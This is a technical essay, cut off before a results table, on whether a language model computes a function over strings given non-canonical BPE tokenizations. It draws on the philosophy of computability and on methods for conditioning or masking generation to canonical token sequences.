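# Non-canonical tokenizations and whether a language model computes a function over strings

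## Strings, tokens and what training leaves open

Large language models are neural networks that read and predict text in chunks called tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the network processes it.

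The same text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Llama 2's tokenizer always splits the word "Tokens" into [Tok, ens]. But its vocabulary also contains "en" and "s", so [Tok, en, s] spells the same word, and so does a sequence of single letters. The network returns an output for each of these sequences, and nothing in its construction forces the outputs to agree.

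This makes it unclear which function the model computes when people talk about "the probability of a sentence" or "the model's answer to a question about a text". It might be a function only on token sequences, which people then interpret as text. It might be a function on text that uses only the tokenizer's own tokenization, or one that adds up the probabilities of all possible tokenizations. Or the network may have learned to treat different tokenizations of a text roughly alike, and so approximate a function on text by itself. The choice matters in practice because researchers routinely report the probability of one token sequence as if it were the probability of the text, and Geh and colleagues point out that the two need not be equal.

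A *string* is a finite sequence of characters or bytes. A *segmentation* of a string is any sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary that spells it out. Many papers call this a "tokenization".

### How byte-pair encoding cuts a word

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression algorithm. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* for translation systems, which then had trouble with words outside their vocabulary.

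The tokenizer first learns its merges from a corpus. It starts with single characters as its only tokens, counts every pair of adjacent tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and adds that merge to the end of an ordered list. It repeats these steps until it has made a preset number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary of four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", each followed by an end-of-word mark, written here as a dot. The first four merges are r + ·, then l + o, then lo + w, then e + r·.

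To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "lower" is not in the dictionary, and it goes like this:

| Merge applied | Result |
|---|---|
| none yet | l, o, w, e, r, · |
| r + · | l, o, w, e, r· |
| l + o | lo, w, e, r· |
| lo + w | low, e, r· |
| e + r· | low, er· |

No merge joins "low" to "er·", so the procedure ends at [low, er·]. Every earlier row of the table is also a valid segmentation of the string, because the small tokens stay in the vocabulary after merges build larger ones. There are three ways to cut "low" and three ways to cut "er·", so the word has nine segmentations, but the tokenizer always returns [low, er·].

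Real tokenizers run the same procedure on bytes, with tens of thousands of merges. Most first split the text at spaces and punctuation, a step called pre-tokenization, so that merges stay inside the resulting pieces.

The order of the merge list determines the tokenization, which can look odd. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, collect examples from the tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. It splits "Thing" into [T, hing], although [Th, ing] is available and looks more sensible, and "Thinging" into [T, hing, ing], although [Th, inging] uses only two tokens. The tokenizer's choice is a convention, and isn't reliably the shortest split or the one a linguist would pick.

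### Encoder, decoder and the canonical segmentation

The cutting procedure is the *encoder*, enc, which maps each string to one token sequence. The *decoder*, dec, joins the characters of the tokens back into a string. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, define a tokenizer as exactly such a pair of maps. Their definition is broad enough to let either map be random, but in ordinary BPE both are deterministic, and together they satisfy

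$$\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(s)) = s \quad \text{for every string } s.$$

Encoding therefore loses no information, and two different strings never have the same encoding, because decoding recovers each string. However, different token sequences can decode to the same string. The sequence [low, e, r·] from the table decodes to "lower" with its end mark, but encoding that string gives [low, er·]. So enc(dec(t)) = t holds for some token sequences t and fails for others.

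The *canonical* segmentation of a string is the one the encoder returns. Any other segmentation of the same string is *non-canonical*. A token sequence t is canonical exactly when decoding and re-encoding it gives back t, that is, when enc(dec(t)) = t.

Vieira, Liu and colleagues prove that, for plain BPE without pre-tokenization, a sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of adjacent tokens in it is canonical on its own, provided each token in the vocabulary encodes to itself. The sequence [low, e, r·] fails because the pair (e, r·) fails. A non-canonical sequence therefore always contains at least one pair of neighbours that the encoder never puts side by side, however ordinary the two tokens are individually. Any prefix of a canonical sequence is also canonical, because its pairs are a subset of the pairs in the whole. This property of prefixes matters a good deal for what training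 can reach.

### How many segmentations there are

A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters. If every substring were a token, we could choose independently whether to cut at each gap, which gives $2^{n-1}$ segmentations. Real vocabularies lack most long substrings, so the true number is lower, but it still grows exponentially with length.

An exact count is easy to get. Let N(j) be the number of ways to segment the first j characters, with N(0) = 1. Then

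$$N(j) = \sum_{i} N(i),$$

where i runs over the positions before j for which characters i + 1 to j form a token. Geh and colleagues do the equivalent with a graph whose nodes are positions in the string and whose edges are tokens, so that each path from start to end is one segmentation. They find 52 segmentations for "Tokens" under Llama 2. That is more than the 32 that the formula allows for six letters, presumably because Llama 2's tokenizer puts a space marker in front of the word, which makes seven characters and a ceiling of 64. The abstract of their paper has more than $10^{267}$.

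Published counts don't always match. For GPT-2, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) give 78 segmentations of "Hello, world" in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, while the 2025 paper on canonical encodings, which shares several of its authors, gives hundreds. A twelve-character string can have at most 2,048 segmentations. Either count is sufficient here.

Each string has one canonical segmentation, while the number of non-canonical ones grows exponentially with the string's length. As the permitted length increases, canonical sequences therefore make up an exponentially shrinking share of the network's possible input sequences.

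### What would make it a function over strings

The network computes a map F from token sequences to outputs. The output might be a probability distribution over the next token, or the probability of the answer "yes" to some fixed question. For next-token distributions, we can imagine listing F in full in a *token-level table*, with one row for every possible token sequence.

A *function over strings* is a rule f that assigns exactly one output to each string. F takes token sequences, so as it stands it isn't one. It yields one directly only under this condition:

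$$F(t) = F(t') \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathrm{dec}(t) = \mathrm{dec}(t').$$

If the condition holds, F has the same value at every segmentation of s. Let f(s) be that value, so that F(t) = f(dec(t)) for every t. If the condition fails for even one pair of segmentations, no f can satisfy this equation, because f would have to take two different values at the same string.

This property is called *segmentation invariance*. Exact invariance is a very strict requirement for a neural network, and people who claim the property for real models generally mean that the outputs are nearly the same across segmentations. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests for this invariance by comparing a model's outputs across segmentations of the same decoded string, so any difference must come from the segmentation.

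Even if F gives different outputs for different segmentations of the same string, we can still use it to define a function over strings. We can decide in advance which segmentation to feed in, or feed in many and combine the results. But the resulting function depends on both F and the rule we choose, and a different rule can give a different function from the same network. Much of the disagreement between the competing views is about whether such a rule counts as part of the model.

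### What pretraining constrains

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training, in which the network learns to predict a very large body of text. Each training text s first goes through the encoder, which gives the canonical sequence $t_1, \dots, t_m$. With an end marker added as $t_{m+1}$, the loss on that text is

$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

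and training adjusts the network's weights to make the total over all texts small.

During training, the tokens to the right of the bar are the true preceding tokens, whatever the network would have predicted itself. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this standard practice, called *teacher forcing*, in their textbook chapter *Large Language Models*. Every context in the loss is therefore a prefix of some canonical sequence, and in plain BPE a prefix of a canonical sequence is also canonical. This has quite different effects on the model's output and on how it processes input.

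Training penalises a network for writing non-canonical continuations, but the penalty shrinks as their probability does. Let c be a canonical prefix and q(v | c) the frequency with which token v follows c in the training data. The average loss at that point is $-\sum_v q(v \mid c) \log p(v \mid c)$, which is smallest when p equals q. If appending v would make the sequence non-canonical, then v never follows c in the data and q(v | c) = 0. If the network gives such tokens a total probability of ε, only 1 − ε remains for the tokens that do occur, and the average loss is at least −log(1 − ε) above its minimum. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.001 for ε = 0.001.

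Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues give an example of how strong the effect can get. They prompted GPT-2 with the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the next token " one", with its leading space, had a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the encoder made that space a separate token, so the proverb could only continue with the token "one", without a space, which had a probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The full text is the same in both cases, but the second token sequence contains a lone space followed by "one", where the encoder would produce the single token " one".

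Even so, the probability of a non-canonical sequence never reaches zero. The last step of the network is the *softmax*, which exponentiates each vocabulary token's real-valued score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. An exponential is always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability at every step, and so does every finite token sequence, canonical or not (setting aside numbers small enough to be rounded to zero). Because the standard architecture doesn't exclude non-canonical sequences, the network has to learn from the data which sequences the tokenizer produces. It learns this imperfectly, and models sometimes generate non-canonical sequences themselves.

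When training uses plain BPE, the loss does not determine how a network reads a non-canonical prefix, such as a question in which "Tokens" is encoded as [Tok, en, s], because no term of the loss contains that prefix. Two networks could give identical next-token distributions after every canonical prefix and very different ones after non-canonical prefixes, yet have equal losses on every possible training corpus encoded this way.

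This is a claim about the loss. The network's behaviour on such input need not be arbitrary, because the same weights process every sequence. The tokens "Tok", "en" and "s" can each occur in canonical sequences elsewhere, and what the network learned about them there may or may not carry over to the unfamiliar combination. The loss doesn't determine whether it does, so finding out requires experiments on trained models.

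In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) test models on non-canonical input and describe it as entirely unseen during training. This is very nearly right for text that has been through a deterministic BPE encoder, but pre-tokenization creates rare exceptions. Vieira, Liu and colleagues give one for GPT-2. When a text consists of "Hi," and two line breaks, the encoder merges the line breaks into one token, but it keeps them separate when the letter "I" follows. A training text that continues with "I" therefore contains a prefix, ending at the second line break, that is not the canonical segmentation of its own string. Some developers deliberately create a larger exception by pretraining models on several segmentations of the same text, and the argument above doesn't apply in the same form to those models.

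### A toy model

The views are easier to compare on a model small enough to write down in full. Its vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and ab, and its tokenizer has a single merge, a + b. The encoder therefore turns the string "ab" into [ab], and [a, b] is a non-canonical segmentation of the same string. The string "ba" contains nothing to merge, so [b, a] is canonical. An end marker closes each complete sequence, and the model gives the complete sequences these probabilities:

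| Token sequence | String | Segmentation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ab] | ab | canonical | 0.60 |
| [a, b] | ab | non-canonical | 0.10 |
| [b, a] | ba | canonical | 0.25 |
| [a] | a | canonical | 0.05 |

All other sequences have probability zero, although a real softmax would give them positive probability. As in a real model, the probabilities in the table are products of next-token probabilities. The model starts with the token a with probability 0.15, follows it with b with probability 2/3, and then always stops, so [a, b] has probability 0.10. A well-trained network would give b a far lower probability after a, since the encoder never places b there. The example uses 2/3 because a realistic value would be too small to have a visible effect on the arithmetic.

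The table covers only what the model writes. For reading, suppose the model is given the text "ab" and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The question's tokens are different from the three above and are the same every time. The model answers yes with probability 0.9 when the text is tokenized as [ab], and with probability 0.6 when it is tokenized as [a, b]. Further pretraining on canonical text would lower the 0.10 in the table, but the 0.6 appears in no term of the loss and could rise or fall.

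## The view that the model computes a function on token sequences

The simplest answer is that a language model computes the function its weights define, which maps token sequences to outputs. In the toy model, the answer "yes" has probability 0.9 after [ab] and 0.6 after [a, b]. On this view, these probabilities are consistent because the two sequences are different inputs, and a function can take different values at different inputs. A conflict appears only if the sequences are treated as the same input because both decode to "ab".

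### The pipeline argument

The encoder, the network and the decoder are three separate programs, and no string enters the network. When a user types "Tokens", the network receives the vocabulary's numbers for "Tok" and "ens". Since the network has an output for every sequence of token numbers up to its maximum length, we can specify the function it computes without mentioning text.

Gastaldi and colleagues build their theory on the same division. In their framework, people want a probability distribution over strings, and they get it by estimating a distribution over token sequences and passing it through the decoder. They observe that tokenization is the only major step in widely used neural models that isn't fully part of end-to-end training. Developers fix the merge list before pretraining, and training doesn't change it.

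Their central theorem shows how the distribution over strings depends on the encoder and decoder as well as the network. Suppose the network perfectly learns the distribution over token sequences that the encoder produces from real text. Decoding then recovers the true distribution over strings if and only if encoding and then decoding leaves that distribution unchanged. Ordinary BPE meets this condition because dec(enc(s)) = s, but a tokenizer that lowercases its input can fail it. If one-word texts are "Polish" 30% of the time and "polish" 70% of the time, a perfect network with a lowercasing tokenizer would give "polish" probability 1, and changing the weights could not restore the capital letter.

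We can also change what a model does with text without changing the network. Suppose we edit the toy model's decoder so that [ab] decodes to "c" while [a, b] still decodes to "ab", and adjust the encoder to match. No two token sequences now spell the same string, so the network is trivially segmentation-invariant, although its outputs for [ab] and [a, b] have not changed. Segmentation invariance therefore depends on the decoder as well as the weights. A defender of the token view can conclude that text-level behaviour belongs to the whole pipeline, and that the network contributes the map F.

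It's hard to point to anything in the network that rules out the edited decoder, even though nobody would want to use it. Philosophers of computing have argued for decades about a very similar problem.

### Symbols and numbers in computability theory

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed set of rules. Textbooks describe such machines as computing functions on numbers, but there are no numbers on the tape. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, takes a machine that doubles a row of strokes and reads its tape under three common textbook conventions. Given three strokes, it leaves six:

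| Convention | Three strokes in, six out | Function computed |
|---|---|---|
| n strokes stand for n | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2n |
| n + 1 strokes stand for n | 2 becomes 5 | 2n + 1 |
| n + 1 strokes for inputs, n for outputs | 2 becomes 6 | 2n + 2 |

The machine does the same thing to the strokes each time. Rescorla concludes that the statement "this machine computes that function" omits a third term, the notation, and has no definite truth value until someone specifies the notation.

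Stewart Shapiro drew a stronger conclusion in *Acceptable Notation* (1982). He argued that machines, and people following algorithms, encounter only marks, so strictly speaking computability applies only to functions on strings of symbols. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, restate the difficulty this raises. For some sets of numbers, such as the code numbers of the true statements of arithmetic, no algorithm decides membership. But if the even numerals name the members of such a set and the odd numerals name all other numbers, a machine can "decide" membership by checking whether a numeral is even. Copeland and Proudfoot (2003), in *Deviant Encodings*, describe related tricks by which a Turing machine solves the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of telling whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

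These tricks put the uncomputable work into the notation, and the debate is over how to rule them out. Shapiro accepted a notation only if some algorithm leads from each numeral to the numeral for the next number. Rescorla instead requires an algorithm that determines which number a numeral names. That requirement already uses the idea of computing a number, so Rescorla argues that Turing's account can't be a non-circular analysis of computing a function on numbers. Copeland and Proudfoot (2010), in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability*, defend Turing against this charge by proposing that a human calculator could do any numerical work equally well in stroke notation. Shapiro and colleagues think this is equivalent to Shapiro's test if calculators have unlimited time and paper.

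### What carries over to tokens

A decoder assigns strings to token sequences as a notation assigns numbers to numerals, so the text-level function depends on the decoder. Replacing "ab" with "c" in the decoder changes that function, just as a new stroke convention changes the numerical function.

The worry about deviant encodings mostly doesn't apply here. An ordinary decoder only looks up each token's characters and joins them, so it does no uncomputable work. Neither does the edited decoder, so both pass Rescorla's test. The test therefore can't establish which decoder is the right one, and it was never meant to. Rescorla counts all three stroke conventions as computable, although the machine computes a different function under each. These tests determine which functions a machine could compute at all. Which function a particular machine is computing is a further question, and Saul Kripke's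 argument about rule-following makes it harder to answer.

Shapiro holds that computation operates on symbols rather than numbers because numbers are abstract, whereas a string of three strokes is partly defined by what its inscriptions look like. Rescorla agrees that numbers have no built-in tie to any particular marks. This supports the token view less than one might expect, because texts are also strings of symbols, in a different alphabet, and Gastaldi and colleagues explicitly give neither alphabet any inherent privilege. If tokens are the proper domain, the reason has to be something about this kind of machine.

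Then there is the number of names. Rescorla defines a notation as a one-to-one pairing of symbols and numbers, and with such a pairing every function on numerals corresponds to exactly one function on numbers. Token sequences and strings don't pair up like this. The closest parallel is in Kalociński and Wrocławski (2022), in *Generalization of Shapiro's theorem to higher arities and noninjective notations*, who allow a number to have several numerals. Write σ(α) for the number that the numeral α names. An operation F on numerals computes a function f on numbers only if

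$$F(\alpha) = \beta \;\implies\; f(\sigma(\alpha)) = \sigma(\beta).$$

So if two numerals name the same number, F must turn them into numerals that name the same number, though the resulting numerals may differ. For example, 1/2 and 2/4 name the same number. Doubling the numerator gives 2/2 and 4/4, which both name 1, so this operation computes a function on rational numbers. Reading off the numerator gives 1 and 2, so it doesn't compute a function on rational numbers unless we require fractions to be in lowest terms, the form that Shapiro and colleagues choose as the standard notation.

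The toy model's yes-or-no answer depends on how the string is tokenized, just as a fraction's numerator depends on how the fraction is written. The model gives 0.9 for one tokenization of "ab" and 0.6 for another, so under its ordinary decoder it computes no function on strings. This supports the token view better than the stroke machine does, because that machine computes some numerical function under every convention, while the network computes no function on text here until someone adds a rule for choosing or combining segmentations. The problem affects only input. When the model generates text, the decoder maps each finished sequence to exactly one string, and the probabilities of [ab] and [a, b] can be added to get the probability of "ab".

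The mismatch comes from the network's outputs, since the decoder is acceptable by the standards of the notation debate. Rescorla shows that when numbers have several names, an uncomputable notation can pass Shapiro's test. He notes that this can be prevented by also requiring an algorithm that can tell when two numerals name the same number. Token sequences meet the corresponding requirement because we can decode any two of them and compare the resulting strings.

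Rescorla also rejects Shapiro's step from "machines handle only symbols" to "machines compute only functions on symbols". A pupil who multiplies 12 by 15 on paper handles only digits, but uses them to compute the product of two numbers. By the same reasoning, a network could compute a function on strings even though no string enters it. I think this is correct, so the bare pipeline argument proves less than it seems to. A defender of the token view can reply that we can prove the multiplication procedure respects what the digits stand for, while nothing in a network's construction ensures that it respects what its tokens stand for.

 

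### From tokens down to vectors

If text lies outside the network only because the encoder replaces it before the first step, then tokens lie outside everything after that step for the same reason. The first step replaces each token number with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and every later layer works only with vectors. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so we could renumber the whole vocabulary and reorder the table of vectors to match, and the later layers would compute the same thing.

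The later layers also accept vectors that match no token. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and gives each a vector of 768 numbers, so nearly all possible vectors of that length belong to no token. Engineers sometimes feed in such vectors when they adjust a prompt's vectors directly instead of choosing words for it. The reasoning for treating token sequences rather than text as the function's real domain therefore seems to favor sequences of vectors, of which token sequences are a tiny part. The same reasoning could extend to patterns of bits, since the chip stores each vector that way.

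A defender might count only the parts that training adjusts as the model. Training adjusts the table of vectors but not the merge list, so the trained part of the system takes tokens as input. This boundary is reasonable for many purposes, but it depends on how developers happened to build the model. If they had frozen the vectors early on and trained only the later layers, the boundary would move, even if the finished network were identical.

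Of the three levels of text, tokens and vectors, tokens are the coarsest at which the architecture guarantees one output per input. Different tokens normally have different vectors, so going from tokens to vectors preserves every distinction and only adds more possible inputs. Restricting the function on vectors to those in the embedding table gives back the function on tokens. Going from tokens to text merges [ab] with [a, b], so the same text may have more than one output.

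This is a good reason to treat token sequences as the model's domain, but they aren't the only one. The network also computes a function on vectors. And if a trained network gave the same output for all segmentations of any given string, it would compute a function on text too, even if no one had guaranteed this in advance.

### Text as the purpose of the model

People train language models on text, pay for the text they produce and grade it. Someone who asks a chatbot to proofread a letter doesn't care which tokens encode it. Saying that the chatbot processes only token numbers seems a bit like saying that a till doesn't add prices because it processes only electrical signals.

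Brauer (2021) gives this objection some support in *The dependence of computability on numerical notations*, arguing that the acceptable notations for a domain are the ones people can use for its usual activities, such as counting with numbers. The test of computability couldn't separate the toy model's ordinary decoder from the edited one, but this standard favors the ordinary decoder, because people who want to read and write "ab" can't do much with a program that prints "c".

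In a later paper, *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013), Rescorla argues that what a physical system computes sometimes depends on what its symbols mean, as well as on the pattern of causes inside it. In one example, a program for finding greatest common divisors runs on two machines, one using base 10 and the other base 13. Given the numerals 115 and 20, the program returns 5, which is right in base 10. In base 13 those numerals name 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. Rescorla concludes that only the base-10 machine computes greatest common divisors, although in a narrow sense both run the same program.

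Rapaport, in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, answers with an example from the programming language Common Lisp, which has separate settings for the base in which it reads numerals and the base in which it prints them. With the reading base set to 13, the same code would correctly handle 187 and 26. The machines run the same algorithm between a reading step and a printing step, and they differ in those two steps. A language model's encoder and decoder likewise come before and after the network, so a defender of the token view can agree that the product processes text but attribute this to the pipeline rather than to the network.

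That reply works for the choice of decoder, but it doesn't settle what to say about the 0.6. If the model's job is to answer questions about text, then 0.9 and 0.6 can't both be the right probability for the same question about "ab", and an engineer would want to call at least one of them a fault. On the token view, F itself has no fault, only two values at two inputs, so any fault must be relative to what people want from the pipeline. But people mostly care how the pipeline handles the inputs it receives in use. The standard encoder always sends "ab" to the network as [ab], so it isn't clear that the value at [a, b] matters to them.

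## The view that only the canonical segmentation counts

Since the standard encoder turns "ab" into [ab] every time, we can define the model's function on text by that route alone:

$$f(s) = F(\mathrm{enc}(s)).$$

The value of f on a string is the network's output on the encoding of that string. The toy model then answers "yes" to the question about "ab" with probability 0.9, and the 0.6 at [a, b] does not affect f. This rule gives every string one output whatever the network's weights are, so it does not require segmentation invariance.

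For text that the model writes, the same rule takes the probability of a string s to be p(enc(s)), the probability of its canonical sequence. But the model also assigns some probability to other segmentations, which a defender of the view has to explain. Vieira and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on canonical encodings, treat that probability as a mistake. A deterministic encoder never produces a non-canonical sequence, however large the corpus, so the correct probability for such a sequence is zero, and any probability the model assigns to it is taken from sequences that do occur.

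### Conditioning on canonicality

In the toy model the canonical sequences have probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05, which add up to 0.90. The missing 0.10 is on [a, b]. So p(enc(s)) isn't a proper probability distribution over strings, because its total falls short of 1. That total is the *canonicality rate*, the probability that a sequence sampled from the model is canonical:

$$Z = \sum_{t\ \text{canonical}} p(t).$$

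The obvious repair is to condition on the sequence being canonical, which means dividing by Z:

$$g(t) = \begin{cases} p(t)/Z & \text{if } t \text{ is canonical} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With Z = 0.90, "ab" rises from 0.60 to 0.667, "ba" from 0.25 to 0.278 and "a" from 0.05 to 0.056. Their ratios stay the same, so "ab" is still 2.4 times as probable as "ba". Vieira and colleagues note that g is the only distribution over canonical sequences that preserves all these ratios.

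They also prove exactly how much conditioning helps. Let p* be the true distribution over token sequences, the one we would get by encoding real text. The usual measure of a model's distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_t p^*(t) \log_2 \frac{p^*(t)}{p(t)},$$

which is the average number of extra bits we need to encode real sequences if we use p in place of p*. Now assume that p* is canonical, meaning that it gives every non-canonical sequence probability zero. Then only canonical sequences contribute to the sum, and for those g(t) = p(t)/Z, so

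$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, g) = \sum_t p^*(t) \log_2 \frac{p^*(t)\, Z}{p(t)} = \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) + \log_2 Z.$$

Conditioning reduces the divergence by $-\log_2 Z$, which is never negative because Z is at most 1. For the toy model the reduction is 0.152 bits. It doesn't depend on p*, so a good model and a bad one with the same Z get the same reduction. Conditioning also adds the same amount to every text's log score, so it never changes which of two texts has the higher canonical score.

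The assumption about p* holds for a deterministic encoder, apart from implementation quirks, but fails if developers deliberately vary the segmentation during training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Are you going to finish that?* that DeepSeek V3's developers randomly split some multi-punctuation tokens into smaller ones during training. The true distribution over its training sequences therefore gives some non-canonical sequences positive probability. A conditioned model would give them zero, so its KL divergence would be infinite.

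The theorem is about predicting token sequences, so even where the assumption holds, the gain may not carry over to text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, point out that the original model can produce the same string from several token sequences, so its distribution over strings may be better than its distribution over sequences. Suppose real texts are "ab" 70% of the time, "ba" 25% and "a" 5%. The original toy model writes "ab" with total probability 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, so its texts already have the right frequencies. Conditioning reduces its divergence over token sequences from 0.156 bits to 0.004, but raises its divergence over strings from zero to 0.004.

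### Sampling from the conditioned model

The simplest way to sample from g is *rejection sampling*, which draws a complete sequence from the original model, keeps it if it is canonical, and otherwise discards it and draws again. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is 1.11 for the toy model but would be 100 for a model with Z = 0.01.

Enforcing canonicality at each step takes less computation. Before the model picks its next token, this method sets the probability of every token that would make the sequence non-canonical to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. For plain BPE, it only has to check each candidate against the last token, because canonicality depends only on adjacent pairs of tokens.

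Step-by-step masking never produces a non-canonical sequence, but it doesn't sample from g. In the toy model, all three possible first tokens are allowed. After a, the original model continues with b two thirds of the time. Masking forbids b, so the model always stops, and "a" inherits the whole 0.15:

| Token sequence | Original model | Exact conditioning | Step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|
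| [ab] | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| [a, b] | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| [b, a] | 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.25 |
| [a] | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.15 |

Exact conditioning spreads the lost 0.10 over all canonical sequences in proportion to their original probabilities. Masking gives all of it to the remaining continuations of *a*. To avoid this, the sampler would have to lower the probability of *a* at the first step, because most continuations of *a* are non-canonical. In a real model, computing that adjustment requires summing over infinitely many possible continuations.

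Vieira and colleagues call the distortion *warping*, and show how to measure and undo it. At each step, we record the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling. The product of these totals along a sequence is its weight. The sequence [a] has weight 1/3, and the other two canonical sequences have weight 1. The average weight over masked samples is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.15/3 = 0.90, which is Z, so we can estimate the canonicality rate from masked samples. If we draw enough of them and resample in proportion to their weights, we can also approximate g as closely as we like.

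Masking also never increases the KL divergence from a canonical p*, but its gain depends on the text. In the toy model, the gain is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits times the true frequency of "a". If "a" makes up 5% of real texts, masking gains 0.079 bits, about half of what exact conditioning gains. At 20%, it gains 0.317 bits, about twice what exact conditioning gains. Masking, though an approximation, can therefore beat exact conditioning when the sequences it inflates are common enough in real text.

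### Gains on real text

Vieira and colleagues measured both methods on held-out text from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of mostly newspaper sentences, and WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia passages. The table gives the original loss and the reduction from each method, all in bits per string:

| Model | Penn Treebank loss | Exact | Masking | WikiText loss | Exact | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
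| GPT-2 small | 201.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 369.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 195.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 334.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 189.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 320.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 171.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 286.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 165.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 264.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 161.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 248.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The exact gain is the same on both corpora, up to rounding, as the theorem requires. It implies values of Z between about 0.25 and 0.57. The GPT-2 samples were cut off at 1,024 tokens, where Z was still falling. Z can be low while the gain is small because one non-canonical pair disqualifies an entire sequence, but halving Z adds only one bit to the gain. None of the gains is much above 1% of the original loss.

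On the Penn Treebank, exact conditioning always did better than masking, but on WikiText, masking did better for every model except GPT-2 medium. Vieira and colleagues still regard exact conditioning as correct in principle, since it preserves the relative probabilities. They didn't test whether either method improves the text the models generate.

One of their own examples makes it hard to treat the leftover probability as mere error. For a WikiText passage about the actor Robert Boulter, GPT-2 put only 2.7% of the text's probability on the canonical segmentation, which ranked fourth among the segmentations they listed. Scoring only the canonical sequence leaves out about 5.2 bits, and dividing by Z recovers at most 2.0 of them for any GPT-2 size in the table. It would be strange to call the rest an error, since the model put that probability on exactly the right text.

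Vieira and colleagues also built the mask into the model itself and continued training. The reasoning is that an ordinary network uses some of its weights to learn which token pairs the encoder produces. Once the mask guarantees this, further training can put those weights to other uses. The training objective was

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\ell_\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\ell_\theta \,\|\, p),$$

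where $\ell_\theta$ is the masked model with adjustable weights θ, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss on the new text, and the second term penalises it for moving away from the original model p. They tried values of λ from 0.001 to 0.2 on the small and medium GPT-2 models, and fine-tuned unmasked versions for comparison.

Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but the mask added very little. With λ = 0.001, the loss of GPT-2 small on the Penn Treebank fell from about 201 bits to 143.7 without the mask and 143.6 with it. For GPT-2 medium the figures were 128.6 and 128.3, and on WikiText the mask lowered the loss by 0.2 bits or less. Perhaps extra training on canonical text already teaches the unmasked model most of what the mask enforces. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the mask might help more if a model were trained with it from scratch, but they didn't have the computing power to try this.

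### Canonical generation

Chatzi and colleagues independently developed step-by-step masking, which they call *canonical generation*, because a customer who pays by the token can be charged two prices for the same text. Checking every step makes sense only if a non-canonical sequence cannot become canonical again as tokens are added, which they prove for the three common types of tokenizer.

For BPE, a forbidden pair stays in the sequence however the text continues. WordPiece encodes text from left to right and always takes the longest token that fits. If a sequence uses a shorter token where a longer one fits, the longer one still fits after more text is added. This argument looks sound, although Vieira and colleagues state that the result fails for longest-match tokenizers such as WordPiece. Unigram tokenizers give each token a score and choose the segmentation with the highest product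 of scores. If another segmentation of the text so far has a higher product than the sequence, it still does after we append the same token to both.

With pre-tokenization, the proof needs an extra condition, which real tokenizers meet except in some cases involving whitespace and English contractions. One exception is two line breaks after "Hi," in GPT-2. They stay separate tokens when the text continues with "I", so a sampler that requires enc(dec(t)) = t at every step could never write that continuation. Vieira and colleagues had the same problem and added a list of exceptions to their test.

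Computing the masked distribution in full requires checking every token in the vocabulary at each step. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this with the *Gumbel-max trick*. The sampler adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability. The token with the highest total is an exact sample from the model's probabilities. To sample from the masked distribution instead, the sampler goes through the tokens from the highest total down and takes the first one that keeps the sequence canonical.

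If the allowed tokens have total probability q, this takes fewer than 1/q checks on average. In the toy model, q is 1/3 after the token a. The forbidden b comes first two thirds of the time and requires a second check, so the average is 1.67. In real models q is usually close to 1, so the first token nearly always passes.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They took outputs that had become non-canonical, went back to the token where this happened, and generated ten continuations with each method. These are their results for German:

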